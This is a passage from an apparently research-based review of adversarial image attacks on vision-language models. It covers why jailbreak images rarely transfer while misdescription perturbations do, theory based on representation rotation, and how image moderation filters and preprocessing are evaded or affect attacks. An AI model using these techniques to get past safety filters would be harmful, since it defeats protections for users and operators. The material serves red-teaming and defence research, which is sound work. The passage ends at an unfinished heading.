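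A simpler explanation may be that the newer perturbations are partly faint pictures of the target. Zhao and colleagues noticed that successful perturbations contain clearer target shapes than failed ones, and that neat, centred targets work best. Nie and colleagues saw recognisable outlines when they amplified O-Attack's perturbations. A commercial encoder could pick up such an outline without sharing any peculiar flaw with CLIP, if it were more sensitive to faint shapes than people are or gave them too much weight. This would also explain why methods that add structure and local detail transfer so much better than the earlier near-uniform noise. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, OpenAI's o3 zoomed in on the middle of an altered image and flagged the area as uncertain, but still gave an answer close to the target picture.

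## Why do images that jailbreak one model usually fail on another?

The best attacks that make a model misdescribe an image now work against commercial models on about three-quarters of images. But jailbreak images mostly fail to transfer even between open models, where no company's filters or image processing interfere.

In 2024 there were good reasons to expect image jailbreaks to transfer between models. Perturbations transferred between image classifiers, and Andy Zou and co-authors had shown in 2023 that strings of text computed on open language models could jailbreak GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. Several groups had also made images that jailbroke a vision-language model when they had full access to it. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether such images would also transfer.

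### More than 40 models and almost no transfer

The study covered more than 40 open VLMs, 18 of which the researchers built. Most belonged to Prismatic, a collection of VLMs that combine different vision encoders, language models and training data. This let the researchers compare models that shared one part and differed in another.

The researchers used the text objective described earlier, with harmful answers as the chosen texts. They optimized each image to work for a set of requests, then tested it on requests they had held back. The images didn't have to resemble photographs, and some started as random noise. Claude 3 Opus rated each answer on whether it was both harmful and useful to someone with bad intentions, and the researchers converted its ratings to a scale from 0 to 100%.

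In one study, researchers attacked 30 models one at a time, and every image jailbroke the model it was made on. Each attack took fewer than 500 optimization steps, whether or not the language model had gone through safety training. The images had little or no effect on any other model, even one that shared a vision encoder or language model with the attacked model.

The researchers then built three ensembles of eight VLMs and made one image for each ensemble. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its ensemble but failed on every model outside it. Jailbreaking eight models took about as many steps as jailbreaking one. Optimizing for much longer didn't make the images transfer. Misdescription attacks, by contrast, usually transfer better when the attacker combines different surrogate models.

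All of these tests ran directly on open models, without input filters, commercial preprocessing or output filters, so none of those layers caused the images to fail. They may still stop some jailbreak images on commercial systems.

### When jailbreak images did transfer

The researchers next looked for cases where transfer would be easier. They took four VLMs that had started with the same encoder, language model and untrained connector. One was trained on a standard dataset, and the other three on that dataset plus extra material. An image made on the first model scored about 87.5% on that model. On the other three, it raised the score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%.

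The attack also weakened as the model kept training on the same data. The researchers made an image on a VLM that had gone through its training data once, then tried it on later versions of that VLM. After three passes, the image scored about 40%, compared with about 30% for the same model without an attack.

One small change to the training procedure completely blocked transfer between VLMs that had started from identical parts. Some developers train the connector and the language model together from the start, while others train the connector alone first and then train both. An image made on a VLM trained the first way had no effect on one trained the second way.

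In the last test, the researchers took the nine closely related VLMs from these experiments, set one aside as the target, and made an image on the other eight. The image now worked nearly as well as an attack can, except when the target was the VLM whose connector was trained alone first. Images made on two models worked better than images made on one, but worse than images made on eight. Schaeffer and colleagues call the models in this test "highly similar" and acknowledge that they have no mathematical definition of the term. An attacker trying to jailbreak a commercial model is unlikely to have eight near-copies of it.

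### Later claims of transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues largely failed to find transferable jailbreak images, but they are careful not to claim that none exist. Other groups have reported more success, but some of those reports are hard to interpret.

Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024) reported that their jailbreak images transferred to several open VLMs. They counted an answer as a success if it did not begin with a listed refusal phrase, so nonsense could count. They also gave no success rates without an attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave one of the target models a request from the paper's main example without any image, it wrote nearly the same harmful answer, so the image may have contributed nothing.

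In 2026, *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* reported that a jailbreak image made on one open model succeeded 32% of the time on three small commercial models, compared with 20% with no attack. This is evidence against the strongest version of the 2024 conclusion, that transfer happens only between near-copies. But the gain was only 12 points, and the test left out the most harmful requests. Two older attacks in the same test averaged 11% and 15%, worse than no attack. In October 2026, *Jailbreak Connectivity* still listed poor transfer between architectures as a limitation of existing image jailbreaks.

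### Models without a separate encoder

Prismatic VLMs attach an image encoder to an existing language model, and this design might prevent transfer. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) studied Chameleon, an open family of models from Meta with a different design. Chameleon converts each image into 1,024 tokens from a fixed vocabulary and processes them together with the text tokens.

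This conversion has no useful gradient, so the researchers tried two approximations of it when computing their images. Images made with one approximation stopped working even on Chameleon-7B once the real conversion was restored, so their failure on other models is weak evidence that jailbreaks don't transfer. Images made with the other still succeeded on 47.5% of the 80 test requests on the real Chameleon-7B, but on none with the larger Chameleon-30B. LLaVA-1.6 complied with 10.0% of the requests when given these images and 8.8% without any attack, a difference of one request.

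Text attacks computed on Chameleon-7B did better, though not reliably. One raised the success rate on LLaVA-1.6 to 41.3%, while another reached only 7.5%. None got above 6.3% on Chameleon-30B, which refused nearly everything and was a hard target for any attack. Still, the LLaVA results suggest that jailbreaks are harder to transfer through images than through text.

### Are there simply too many possible images?

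Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an attacker has too much freedom when optimizing an image. A text attack of 20 tokens, with a vocabulary of 160,000, has about $10^{104}$ possible versions. An image of 512 × 512 pixels has

$$256^{512 \times 512 \times 3} \approx 10^{1{,}900{,}000}$$

The optimizer has so many options that it can easily find an image that works on one model, or on eight at once, without exploiting a weakness that other models share. This would explain why attacking eight models took no longer than attacking one.

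But the number of possible versions alone can't explain why misdescription attacks transfer. With the usual budget, a misdescription attack on a 224 × 224 image can set most of the image's 150,528 numbers to any of 33 values, which allows about $10^{229{,}000}$ versions. That is far fewer than the number above but still vastly more than any text attack has. Transfer probably depends on how many of those versions the objective rules out, and M-Attack's random crops, for example, rule out a great many.

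*FORCE* (2025) offers the related explanation that jailbreak images rely on features specific to the model they were made on, so small differences between models are enough to make the images fail.

### Same function, different representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose a more precise explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. Two models can give the same answers while storing information differently. A change to the input will then affect both, but a change made directly to one model's internal vectors may do nothing useful in the other.

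Suppose a network turns an input $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$ of $H$ numbers, which is its internal representation. It then computes its output from that vector using a list of weights $w$:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

A second network uses the same vectors after a rotation, described by a matrix $Q$, and has weights that compensate for the rotation:

$$\tilde{\phi}(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde{w} = Q^{\top} w$$

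The two networks compute exactly the same function, because

$$\tilde{f}(x) = (Q^{\top} w) \cdot (Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w \cdot (Q Q^{-1} \phi(x)) = f(x)$$

This holds for every input, so if an attacker changes $x$ to $x + \delta$, both networks' outputs change by the same amount and the attack transfers perfectly.

Now suppose the attacker adds a vector $d$ to the internal representation. The first network's output changes by $w \cdot d$, but the second network's output changes by

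$$\tilde{w} \cdot d = w \cdot (Qd)$$

These are equal only if the rotation happens to preserve the part of $d$ that the weights respond to.

For example, suppose the first network has $\phi(x) = (3, 1)$ and $w = (2, 0)$, so its output is 6. The second network stores the same two numbers in the opposite order (a reflection, which the argument also allows), so it has $\tilde{\phi}(x) = (1, 3)$, $\tilde{w} = (0, 2)$ and the same output of 6. Adding $(1, 0)$ to the internal vector raises the first network's output to 8. In the second network, the same addition changes a number that has a weight of zero, so the output stays at 6.

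### The transfer ratio

How much of an internal attack should survive a random rotation? If the attacker can add a vector of length at most $\varepsilon$, the best choice points in the same direction as the weights:

$$d^* = \varepsilon \frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

This changes the first network's output by $\varepsilon\|w\|$ and the second network's by $\varepsilon\, w \cdot (Qw) / \|w\|$. Dividing the second change by the first gives the transfer ratio:

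$$R = \frac{w \cdot (Qw)}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and its rotated copy $Qw$. A ratio of 1 means full transfer, 0 means no effect, and a negative ratio means the attack pushes the second network the wrong way.

If $Q$ is a completely random rotation, $Qw$ is equally likely to point in any direction. $R$ then behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the average of $R$ is 0. The squares of the vector's $H$ coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages $1/H$. The variance of $R$ is therefore $1/H$. When $H$ is large, $R$ is close to normally distributed, and its average size is

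$$\mathbb{E}|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

Several of the language models that Gupta and colleagues tested use vectors of 4,096 numbers. For that length, the formula gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi \times 4096}} \approx 0.0125$$

On average, the second network would feel about an eightieth of the effect, and half the time in the wrong direction.

The chance of strong transfer is much smaller still. For any $t$ between 0 and 1,

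$$\Pr(|R| \ge t) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{(H-1)\,t^2}{2}\right)$$

With $H = 4096$, the chance of even a tenth of the effect transferring is less than 3 in a billion.

This model could also explain the ensembles of eight. In 4,096 dimensions, eight random directions are almost perpendicular, so a single vector can point partly along all of them. It would have about $1/\sqrt{8}$, or 35%, of the maximum effect on each network. A ninth network with its own random rotation would be no more affected than before. This explanation extends the proof, and Gupta and colleagues did not test it on VLMs.

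Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks are not random rotations of each other. The proof shows that transfer *can* fail even when two models behave identically, but experiments are needed to determine whether this happens in practice.

### Tests on classifiers and language models

In the simplest experiment, Gupta and colleagues used ten image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting values. Attacks that altered the images worked about as well on new classifiers as on the ones used to make them, or slightly worse. Attacks that altered the vectors inside the networks worked on the original classifiers but mostly failed on new ones, even when made on up to seven classifiers at once. Changes to the first layer's vectors occasionally transferred, perhaps because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much.

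For language models, the researchers compared text attacks with "soft prompts", vectors fed straight into the model in place of words. They optimized soft prompts on eight models and tried each one on other models with the same vector length, but the soft prompts rarely worked. They also worked inconsistently on the models they were made for, so this part of the evidence is weaker.

The researchers then created 13 versions of one Llama model by fine-tuning it on different data and for different lengths of time. Soft prompts transferred consistently between these versions. The vectors for the same text pointed in nearly the same direction in any two versions, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

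However, CKA, the similarity measure from the previous section, was as high as 0.99 for some pairs of independently developed models. Because CKA ignores rotation, two models that organized information alike but stored it in different directions would have a high CKA and a cosine near zero. That is close to the situation in the proof.

Similarity between models also matters for text jailbreaks, although the direction of their vectors should not matter there. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 10,329 text inputs on 20 open language models. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. They measured similarity by whether the same prompts were close neighbours in both models, which, like CKA, ignores rotation. Making one model more similar to another also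 increased transfer, so the relationship is at least partly causal. But transfer was also strong between some dissimilar models, so other factors matter too.

### Is an image an input or an internal change?

An obvious objection to applying this theory to jailbreak images is that an image is an input, and every VLM receives the same pixels, just as every language model receives the same words. The proof implies that a jailbreak image would transfer perfectly between two VLMs if they computed the same function of those pixels.

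Gupta and colleagues argue that text is the natural input for the language model inside a VLM, while an image reaches it as vectors from the connector. They compare this to a brain implant. To the language model, a jailbreak image is therefore more like a soft prompt than a sentence. Two of their experiments support this interpretation, but it is not part of the proof.

In the first, they computed text jailbreaks, without any image, on pairs of Prismatic VLMs and tried them on 14 others. Success on the new models ranged from 0 to 100%, and transfer seemed stronger between VLMs whose language models came from the same family. The choice of vision encoder made little or no difference. So the models to which jailbreak images had failed to transfer were not immune to transferred jailbreaks in general.

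In the second experiment, the researchers looked for where images stop transferring. Just after the connector, no two of the VLMs represented ordinary images similarly. By the language model's final layer, VLMs with the same language model had very similar representations again. The researchers then skipped the encoder and connector and optimized the vectors that enter the language model. These attacks did transfer to other VLMs. An outsider couldn't use them on a commercial model, which accepts images, not internal vectors, but their success suggests that the connector is a large part of why images fail to transfer.

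This fits the earlier finding that training the connector alone first was enough to block transfer. But the two studies share an author and a collection of models, so they are not fully independent. The second experiment is slightly at odds with the theory, because the attacks transferred from the point where the models' representations of images were least alike. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the language models being similar enough to react to the same vectors, while each connector turns the same image into different ones.

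Chameleon has no connector of this kind, so its results need another explanation. Gupta and colleagues suspect that Chameleon models also represent images too differently from one another, but they didn't test any models that fuse image and text tokens.

### Why misdescription attacks transfer anyway

Misdescription attacks also enter through the image and pass through the connector. One likely reason they still work on another model is that they give it something it can already interpret.

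Suppose the target's encoder $\tilde{f}$ produces the same vectors as the surrogate $f$, but rotated. A misdescription attack brings $f(x+\delta)$ close to $f(x_{tar})$, where $x_{tar}$ is the target picture. Then

$$\tilde{f}(x + \delta) = Q^{-1} f(x+\delta) \approx Q^{-1} f(x_{tar}) = \tilde{f}(x_{tar})$$

The rotation makes no difference because the target's encoder produces nearly the same vectors as it would for the real second picture, and the target's own connector has learned to interpret those vectors. If the second picture shows a child eating cake, the model describes that scene.

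A jailbreak image made with the text objective has to produce vectors that push the language model into an answer it would normally refuse, with no second picture to match. Training makes different VLMs respond similarly to photographs of cake, but does little to make them respond similarly to strange vectors combined with a harmful request.

The result for shared encoders supports this. Some of the Prismatic VLMs had the same encoder, and their developers trained only the connector and the language model. A jailbreak image would therefore have produced the same embedding in the attacked model and the target, yet it still failed to transfer. By contrast, both models would probably have interpreted an embedding that resembled a picture of cake as cake.

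The equation follows from Gupta and colleagues' mathematics, but applying it to commercial models is an inference. Their VLM experiments all tested jailbreaks. Nie and colleagues used CKA to measure the kind of similarity the equation depends on, but only between open models.

The two kinds of attack also differ in method, not only in goal. Most jailbreak images are made by raising the probability of a chosen text. Dong and colleagues tried this method for misdescription on Bard, and it was the weaker one there too. Luke Bailey and co-authors used an ensemble of two VLMs to make images for purposes other than jailbreaking, and these also failed to transfer. So part of the gap may come from optimizing through the whole VLM, whether or not the chosen text is harmful.

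It is also easier to make a model misdescribe an image. The attacker only needs the model's description of one picture to roughly match one other picture. The jailbreak images in these studies usually had to work for many different requests and produce useful answers. Gupta and colleagues note that the image attacks other groups have transferred tend to aim for one particular output, provoke toxic language in general, or put readable meaning in the picture. They say it is still unclear which of these differences matters most.

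## What do filters on inputs and outputs stop?

Jailbreak images mostly fail to transfer between open models, even when there are no filters. Commercial systems add filters on both the image and the answer, which mainly catch recognisably prohibited content. These filters are unlikely to catch an attack that makes a model mistake a castle for a child eating cake, because both subjects are harmless.

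### What the companies disclose

The simplest check compares an upload with known images. A program computes a hash, a short code that identifies the image, and looks it up in a database. Anthropic's *CSAM Detection and Reporting* (2026) describes such a check for known child sexual abuse material. Hash matching can't find a prohibited picture that isn't in the database, so some companies also use classifiers that analyse the picture itself. OpenAI offers one to approved organisations. Google's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes another, which Google applies to the Claude models it hosts, in addition to Anthropic's own filters. The same Claude model can therefore have different filters depending on where a customer buys access.

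A second kind of check looks for text in images. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes a scanner that extracted any words from an uploaded image and ran them through a moderation model, in case someone had put a forbidden question in the picture instead of typing it. A perturbation contains no words, so a scanner like this has nothing to extract. OpenAI's current moderation guide doesn't mention the scanner, but OpenAI may still use it.

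Moderation models are broader filters. The one described in OpenAI's *Moderation* accepts text and images and returns a score from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories. Only six of the categories cover images: two for violence, three for self-harm and one for sexual content. A picture sent without text scores 0 for hate, whatever it shows. The model doesn't block content itself. If a developer requests moderation scores along with an answer, the main model still answers, and the developer decides what to do with the scores. The moderation model can flag a refusal that discusses harmful content, so a flagged answer doesn't prove that a jailbreak worked. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives accuracy figures only for text and reports no tests on adversarial images.

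Google has two layers of protection. According to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, built-in protections against severe harms, such as child exploitation and dangerous weapons, apply to every prompt and response, and customers can't turn them off. The second layer is a set of adjustable filters, which are off by default on recent models. Google's *Safety settings* lists five, including one for jailbreaks. The jailbreak filter is the closest any of these companies comes to describing a filter for attacks instead of harmful content, but Google doesn't say whether it can detect a perturbed image. The error code "safety" can mean that a filter blocked either the input or the answer, so a tester can't tell which.

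Anthropic's filters can be harder to notice. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes classifiers, themselves versions of Claude, that monitor conversations for particular violations. When one detects a likely violation, Anthropic can add instructions to Claude's prompt to steer the answer, or in a few cases stop Claude from answering. A tester who gets a cautious answer may not know whether it came from these instructions or from refusals Claude learned in training.

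### How much a second check adds

The most detailed public figures on layered filters are for a product that creates images rather than describing them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test with text prompts written to produce prohibited images. The system generated 3,112 images, and OpenAI's automated grader judged that 685 broke the rules. A check on the prompt caught 77.2% of these, and a check on images caught 87.3%. Together, the two checks caught 96.1% and missed 27 images.

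If the two checks made their mistakes independently, they would both miss

$$(1 - 0.772) \times (1 - 0.873) \approx 2.9\%$$

of the prohibited images. The actual figure was 3.9%, so the checks missed the same images somewhat more often than chance would predict. Even so, the prompt check caught 60 of the 87 images that the image check missed. The overlap was also slightly above chance in the product's "thinking" mode, where the model reasons before it draws. There the two checks caught 47.8% and 76.9% of prohibited images. Independent mistakes would have let 12.0% through, and the actual figure was 12.5%.

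This is good evidence for using more than one check, but OpenAI reports no test with perturbed images. A perturbation that misled several image checks at once would remove much of the benefit.

### Rejection is different from resistance

The 2023 Bard study still provides the clearest example of a system rejecting perturbed images. Dong and colleagues also gave the 100 images from their Bard test to three other commercial systems, including ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, and GPT-4V, OpenAI's first GPT-4 model to accept images. They counted an attack as successful only when the system got the main object wrong.

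| System | Misdescribed | Rejected | Misdescribed, among images not rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 22% | 5% | 23% |
| Bing Chat | 26% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-4V | 45% | 0% | 45% |
| ERNIE Bot | 86% | 0% | 86% |

The systems handled the unaltered images well. None of the four rejected more than one of them or misdescribed more than four.

By the first column, Bing Chat was nearly as hard to mislead as Bard. But it admitted only 70 of the 100 images and misdescribed 26 of those. An attack's overall success rate is the product of two separate rates:

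$$P(\text{misled}) = P(\text{admitted}) \times P(\text{misled} \mid \text{admitted}) = 0.70 \times 0.37 \approx 0.26$$

Bing Chat was considerably easier to mislead than Bard once an image got past its filters. Much of its apparent robustness came from rejecting images.

The 37% does not show how often the attack would have succeeded if Bing Chat had rejected nothing. The 30 rejected images may have had unusually strong perturbations, or just unusually visible ones. Without rejections, the overall rate could have been anywhere from 26%, if none of those images misled Bing Chat, to 56%, if all of them did. GPT-4V's 45% falls within that range, so the two systems may have been about equally vulnerable apart from the rejections. Dong and colleagues say GPT-4V's rate was higher because it gave vague descriptions of altered images, whereas Bing Chat rejected them.

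A rejection is usually better than a confident wrong answer, but it still leaves the user without a description. If a study reports only the attack's success rate, readers can't see how often this happens, and a system that rejects many images looks as if it understands them.

### Why a filter can be misled too

A classifier used as a filter is also a machine-learning model, and it can have the same weakness as the model it protects. Many open image filters consist of an encoder such as CLIP with a small classifier on top. In simplified form, the filter computes

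$$s(x) = \sigma\big(w \cdot f(x) + b\big)$$

and rejects the image if $s(x)$ is above a threshold. Here $f(x)$ is the image's embedding, $w$ is a list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. Suppose a prohibited picture gives $w \cdot f(x) + b = 1$, for a score of 0.73, and the threshold is 0.5. If a perturbation lowers that sum by 1.5, the score falls to 0.38 and the picture passes.

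An attacker who can't see a commercial filter doesn't know $w$ or $f$. But if the filter's encoder responds to images much as an open one does, a perturbation that changes the open encoder's embedding may also change the filter's score. Misdescription attacks transfer for the same reason.

Dong and colleagues tested adversarial images against two of Bard's filters, one of which rejected violent, bloody or pornographic images. After they altered 100 such images using open encoders, Bard failed to reject 36 of them.

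The other filter rejected photographs containing faces, because Bard would not describe people at the time. The researchers altered 100 photographs from each of two collections to fool three open face-detection models, and counted an attack as successful whenever Bard gave a description.

| Photographs | Budget 16/255 | Budget 32/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 pixels | 4% | 7% |
| 250 × 250 pixels | 8% | 38% |

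Doubling the budget made a large difference for the small photographs but little for the large ones. Dong and colleagues suggest that attacks work better at lower resolutions. This is plausible if Bard shrank the large photographs and blurred the perturbation, but the two collections contain different photographs, so resolution may not be the only cause. At the usual budget, the difference in successes is only four photographs. The study also gives no success rate for unaltered faces, so a few of the successes may be photographs that Bard would have described without the attack.

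### One perturbation, two goals

Fooling a filter is only useful if the image still has its intended effect. In the test on violent and pornographic images, the researchers wanted the filter to miss what the picture showed but Bard to describe it correctly. These goals conflict because a perturbation that disguises the picture from the filter may also disguise it from Bard.

Dong and colleagues found some images that fooled the filter but that Bard still described correctly. They attribute this to the fairly low success rate of their misdescription attack. They don't report how many of the 36 images Bard described correctly. If Bard misdescribed 23% of them, as it did with the images it accepted in the main test, it described about 28 correctly. The real number may be lower, since an image altered enough to fool the filter is probably also more likely to fool Bard.

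The approximation from the first section shows how such a conflict uses up the perturbation budget. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the score for the intended effect at number $i$ in the image, and let $h_i$ be the gradient of a second score, which rises as the filter becomes less likely to reject the image. A small perturbation $\delta$ raises the two scores by about

$$\sum_i g_i \delta_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_i h_i \delta_i$$

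A single change can help with both goals where $g_i$ and $h_i$ have the same sign, but where the signs differ, any change that helps with one hurts the other. Suppose every $g_i$ and $h_i$ has the same size and the signs agree for 60% of the numbers. An attacker who treats the goals equally can then raise each score by only 60% of the increase possible if it were the only goal, because changes to the other 40% raise one score by lowering the other.

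The conflict is worse when the filter and the main model use similar encoders. In the extreme case, the perturbation gives a prohibited picture the same embedding as a harmless one. The picture then passes the filter, but the attack fails because the model describes the harmless picture instead.

With a jailbreak image, the harmful request is usually in the text, which a filter can read no matter what the attacker does to the image. The image must also make the model write a harmful answer, which an output filter may block.

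When a misdescription attack makes a model describe one harmless picture as another, there is nothing harmful for a filter to detect, which is probably one reason these attacks succeed so often on commercial systems. If the second picture were violent, a filter might catch the attack, since it could also classify the altered image as violent.

### Tests of moderation models

Moderation models make mistakes even without an attack. *UnsafeBench* (2024) tested eight image safety classifiers, three of them built on general-purpose VLMs, on about 10,000 images. The classifiers were less effective and less robust on AI-generated images than on real ones.

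The most informative attack test comes from Meta's *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024), which introduced an open moderation model that can check either a user's prompt, including the image, or the main model's answer. The researchers attacked this moderation model with full access to its internals, using 100 harmful conversations that included images. The figures show the share of these conversations that it wrongly passed as safe.

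| Perturbation budget | Checking the prompt | Checking the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 21% | 6% |
| 8/255 | 70% | 22% |
| 128/255 | 82% | 27% |
| 255/255 | 82% | 27% |

With half the usual limit on pixel changes, the attack got most harmful prompts past the input filter. Filtering the output worked far better, even at a limit of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the whole image. This is probably because a harmful answer is still in plain text, however the image is changed. Even so, the attack raised the share of harmful answers that got past the output filter from 6% to 27%.

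Answers are also easier to judge than prompts when there is no attack. Chi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks "how do I buy this" about a picture of several objects, where whether the request is harmful depends on which object the user means. On Meta's own test set, the model caught 62% of harmful prompts and 92% of harmful answers, and wrongly flagged 5% of safe prompts and 2% of safe answers.

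These attack figures are close to a worst case for the filter, because the attackers had its weights and, for the answer check, also knew the harmful answer in advance. An attacker on a commercial system normally has neither. Chi and colleagues point out that such an attacker would also have to get past the main model's own training. But combining defences doesn't make a system safe. Yang, Wang and colleagues report in *Multi-Faceted Attack* (2026) that attacks designed against stacked defences succeeded on commercial models.

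### Making harmless images look dangerous

An attacker could also try to make a filter reject harmless images. Chi and colleagues wrote in a footnote that this did not seem to be a useful goal, but Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) disagree in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*. They imagine someone, perhaps a competitor of the company that runs the filter, posting altered photographs of pets and landscapes online. People who downloaded them and uploaded them to the company's service would have their requests rejected for no visible reason. If this happened often enough, the company might loosen its filter or turn it off.

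The researchers tested four open moderation models, including Llama Guard 3 Vision, with ordinary photographs that the models almost never flagged. With full access to a model and the usual perturbation limit of 16/255, they made it flag 75.6 to 85.9% of the photographs in one set. They paired the photographs with realistic requests that they had not used when making the perturbations, so the attack didn't depend on knowing what a user would ask.

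However, images made on one moderation model fooled the others only 0.7 to 3.7% of the time. Shi and colleagues attribute this poor transfer to the models' different vision encoders.

That rate is much lower than the 36% on Bard's filter for violent and pornographic images, but the two attacks had different aims. Dong and colleagues combined several encoders and chose a method meant to transfer. Shi and colleagues made each image on a single model and considered low transfer an advantage, since a competitor would not want to disrupt its own filter. The low figure shows that an attack can work very well on one filter and almost never on another, but moderation models may still be vulnerable to transferred attacks, since misdescription attacks also transferred poorly to commercial models until researchers redesigned them.

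None of the four models in this test was a commercial filter. Few results have been published on commercial image filters, and the figures for Bard are more than three years old.

### What Gemini's safety settings changed

Google's filters are adjustable, so a tester can change the filter while keeping the same model, which is rarely possible on a commercial system. Li, Chen and Ho did this with Gemini Pro Vision, an early Gemini model, in *Retention Score* (2025). They used 400 computer-generated pictures of faces, along with text openings that tend to make language models produce toxic continuations. A separate classifier estimated the probability that each answer was toxic.

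Their score for one picture and prompt is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}} \; \max\big(0,\; p_{\text{non-toxic}} - p_{\text{toxic}}\big)$$

and the overall score is the average. The highest possible score is $\sqrt{\pi/2}$, or about 1.253, which would mean that every answer was certainly non-toxic.

| System and filter setting | Score | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, block none | 0.247 | 20% |
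| Gemini, block few | 1.193 | 95% |
| GPT-4V | 1.206 | 96% |
| Gemini, block some | 1.238 | 99% |
| Gemini, block most | 1.245 | 99% |

Turning the filter on at its weakest setting produced nearly all of the improvement. Stricter settings added very little, partly because there was little left to improve.

The researchers counted every blocked prompt as having zero toxicity, so a useless filter that blocked everything would get the maximum score of 1.253. The scores don't separate prompts that Gemini answered harmlessly from prompts the filter blocked, which is the same problem as with Bing Chat's rejections.

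The pictures were not adversarial either. Li, Chen and Ho instead prove that, under certain assumptions, the score gives a minimum size for any perturbation that could make the answers toxic. They measure size by the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the image. If those numbers run from 0 to 1, a perturbation that uses the full budget of 16/255 on a 224 × 224 image has a size of

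$$\frac{16}{255} \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 24.3$$

Even a perfect score would apply only to perturbations about a twentieth of that size, so the result does not guarantee protection against the attacks in this literature.

The comparison still shows how much a test result can depend on one setting. Google leaves the adjustable filters off by default on current models, citing "the model's inherent safety". The 20% score for Gemini Pro Vision without filters doesn't show whether newer models are inherently safe, because Google has trained them differently.

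## What do resizing, compression and purification do to a perturbation?

Preprocessing changes an image, whereas a filter only accepts or rejects it, and it treats ordinary and perturbed images alike. Companies preprocess images mostly to save computation, but doing so can blur or erase a perturbation before the image reaches the vision encoder.

### What the companies document

OpenAI and Anthropic publish enough detail for an outsider to work out the size at which a model receives an image. These are the results for a small square image and for a frame of 4K video:

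| Model and setting | 224 × 224 image | 3,840 × 2,160 image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, default | unchanged | unchanged |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | unchanged | about 2,105 × 1,184 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "low" | unchanged | 512 × 288 |
| GPT-4o, "high" | unchanged | 1,365 × 768 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | unchanged | 2,576 × 1,449 |
| Earlier Claude models | unchanged | 1,456 × 819 |

The column for the small image matters most for the research because Jia and colleagues started from photographs 224 pixels square, which fall below all of these limits. These images don't need padding at the edges either, since 224 is a multiple of both 28 and 32, the two companies' patch sizes. The high success rates on commercial models are therefore weak evidence of how well perturbations survive heavy downscaling.

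OpenAI first fits an image within a limit on the length of its sides, then counts the patches needed to cover it:

$$\left\lceil \frac{\text{width}}{32} \right\rceil \times \left\lceil \frac{\text{height}}{32} \right\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. At the "high" setting, GPT-6 Astra accepts at most 2,500 patches, and OpenAI shrinks any image that needs more. At the default setting, OpenAI rejects any image that needs more than 30,000. In an example from OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, a 6,000 × 6,000 image sent to GPT-5.6 needs 35,344 patches, so OpenAI rejects it at the "original" setting and shrinks it to 2,500 patches at "high".

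Older OpenAI models such as GPT-4o use tiles instead, and OpenAI charges for each 512-pixel square needed to cover the resized image. If the encoder also processes the tiles separately, a perturbation pattern that spans the whole image is split among them.

Claude's rule is similar, with 28-pixel patches. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains that the patch limit usually determines the final size. Older Claude models allow up to 1,568 pixels on each side and 1,568 patches in total. A scanned page of 1,075 × 1,520 pixels meets the first limit but needs 2,145 patches, so Anthropic shrinks it to 924 × 1,307, then pads the right and bottom edges to fill the last patches. Customers can choose to have oversized images rejected instead.

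File size limits can force an attacker to alter an image before uploading it. Anthropic's own API accepts up to 10 MB per image, measured after an encoding that makes the file about a third larger. Google Cloud limits direct uploads to *Gemini 3 Pro* to 7 MB. A 3,840 × 2,160 image takes up nearly 25 MB uncompressed, at one byte per colour value, and lossless compression does little to shrink noise. An attacker may therefore have to save a perturbed image of that size as a lossy JPEG to upload it.

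For Gemini 3 and 4, Google lists budgets of 280 to 2,240 tokens per image, with a default of 1,120, but gives no pixel dimensions. Under the rule in its May 2026 guide, an image of up to 384 pixels a side counted as one unit. Google cut larger images into squares, with sides roughly equal to the image's shorter side divided by 1.5, and scaled each square to 768 × 768 pixels. By that rule, a 960 × 540 image and a 3,840 × 2,160 image both become six tiles, but Google would enlarge the first image's 360-pixel squares and shrink the second's 1,440-pixel squares, so the same perturbation would fare very differently in the two.

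Google offered this only as a rough formula for counting tokens. In *Strange image token counting with gemini-2.0-flash*, a post on Google's forum, a developer reported counts that did not match the formula, so it may not describe the image the encoder receives. Google's *Vision understanding* states that for the open Gemma 4 models, the token budget determines how much an image shrinks. Gemini may work the same way, but that is a guess.

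Anthropic's and Google's guides, like OpenAI's, don't give the formula for blending pixels when resizing an image or specify whether the company recompresses uploads. Anthropic mentions "format conversion, and orientation correction" without giving details. Because these steps can differ, two systems can shrink an image to the same dimensions and still give their encoders different pixels.

### Shrinking an image

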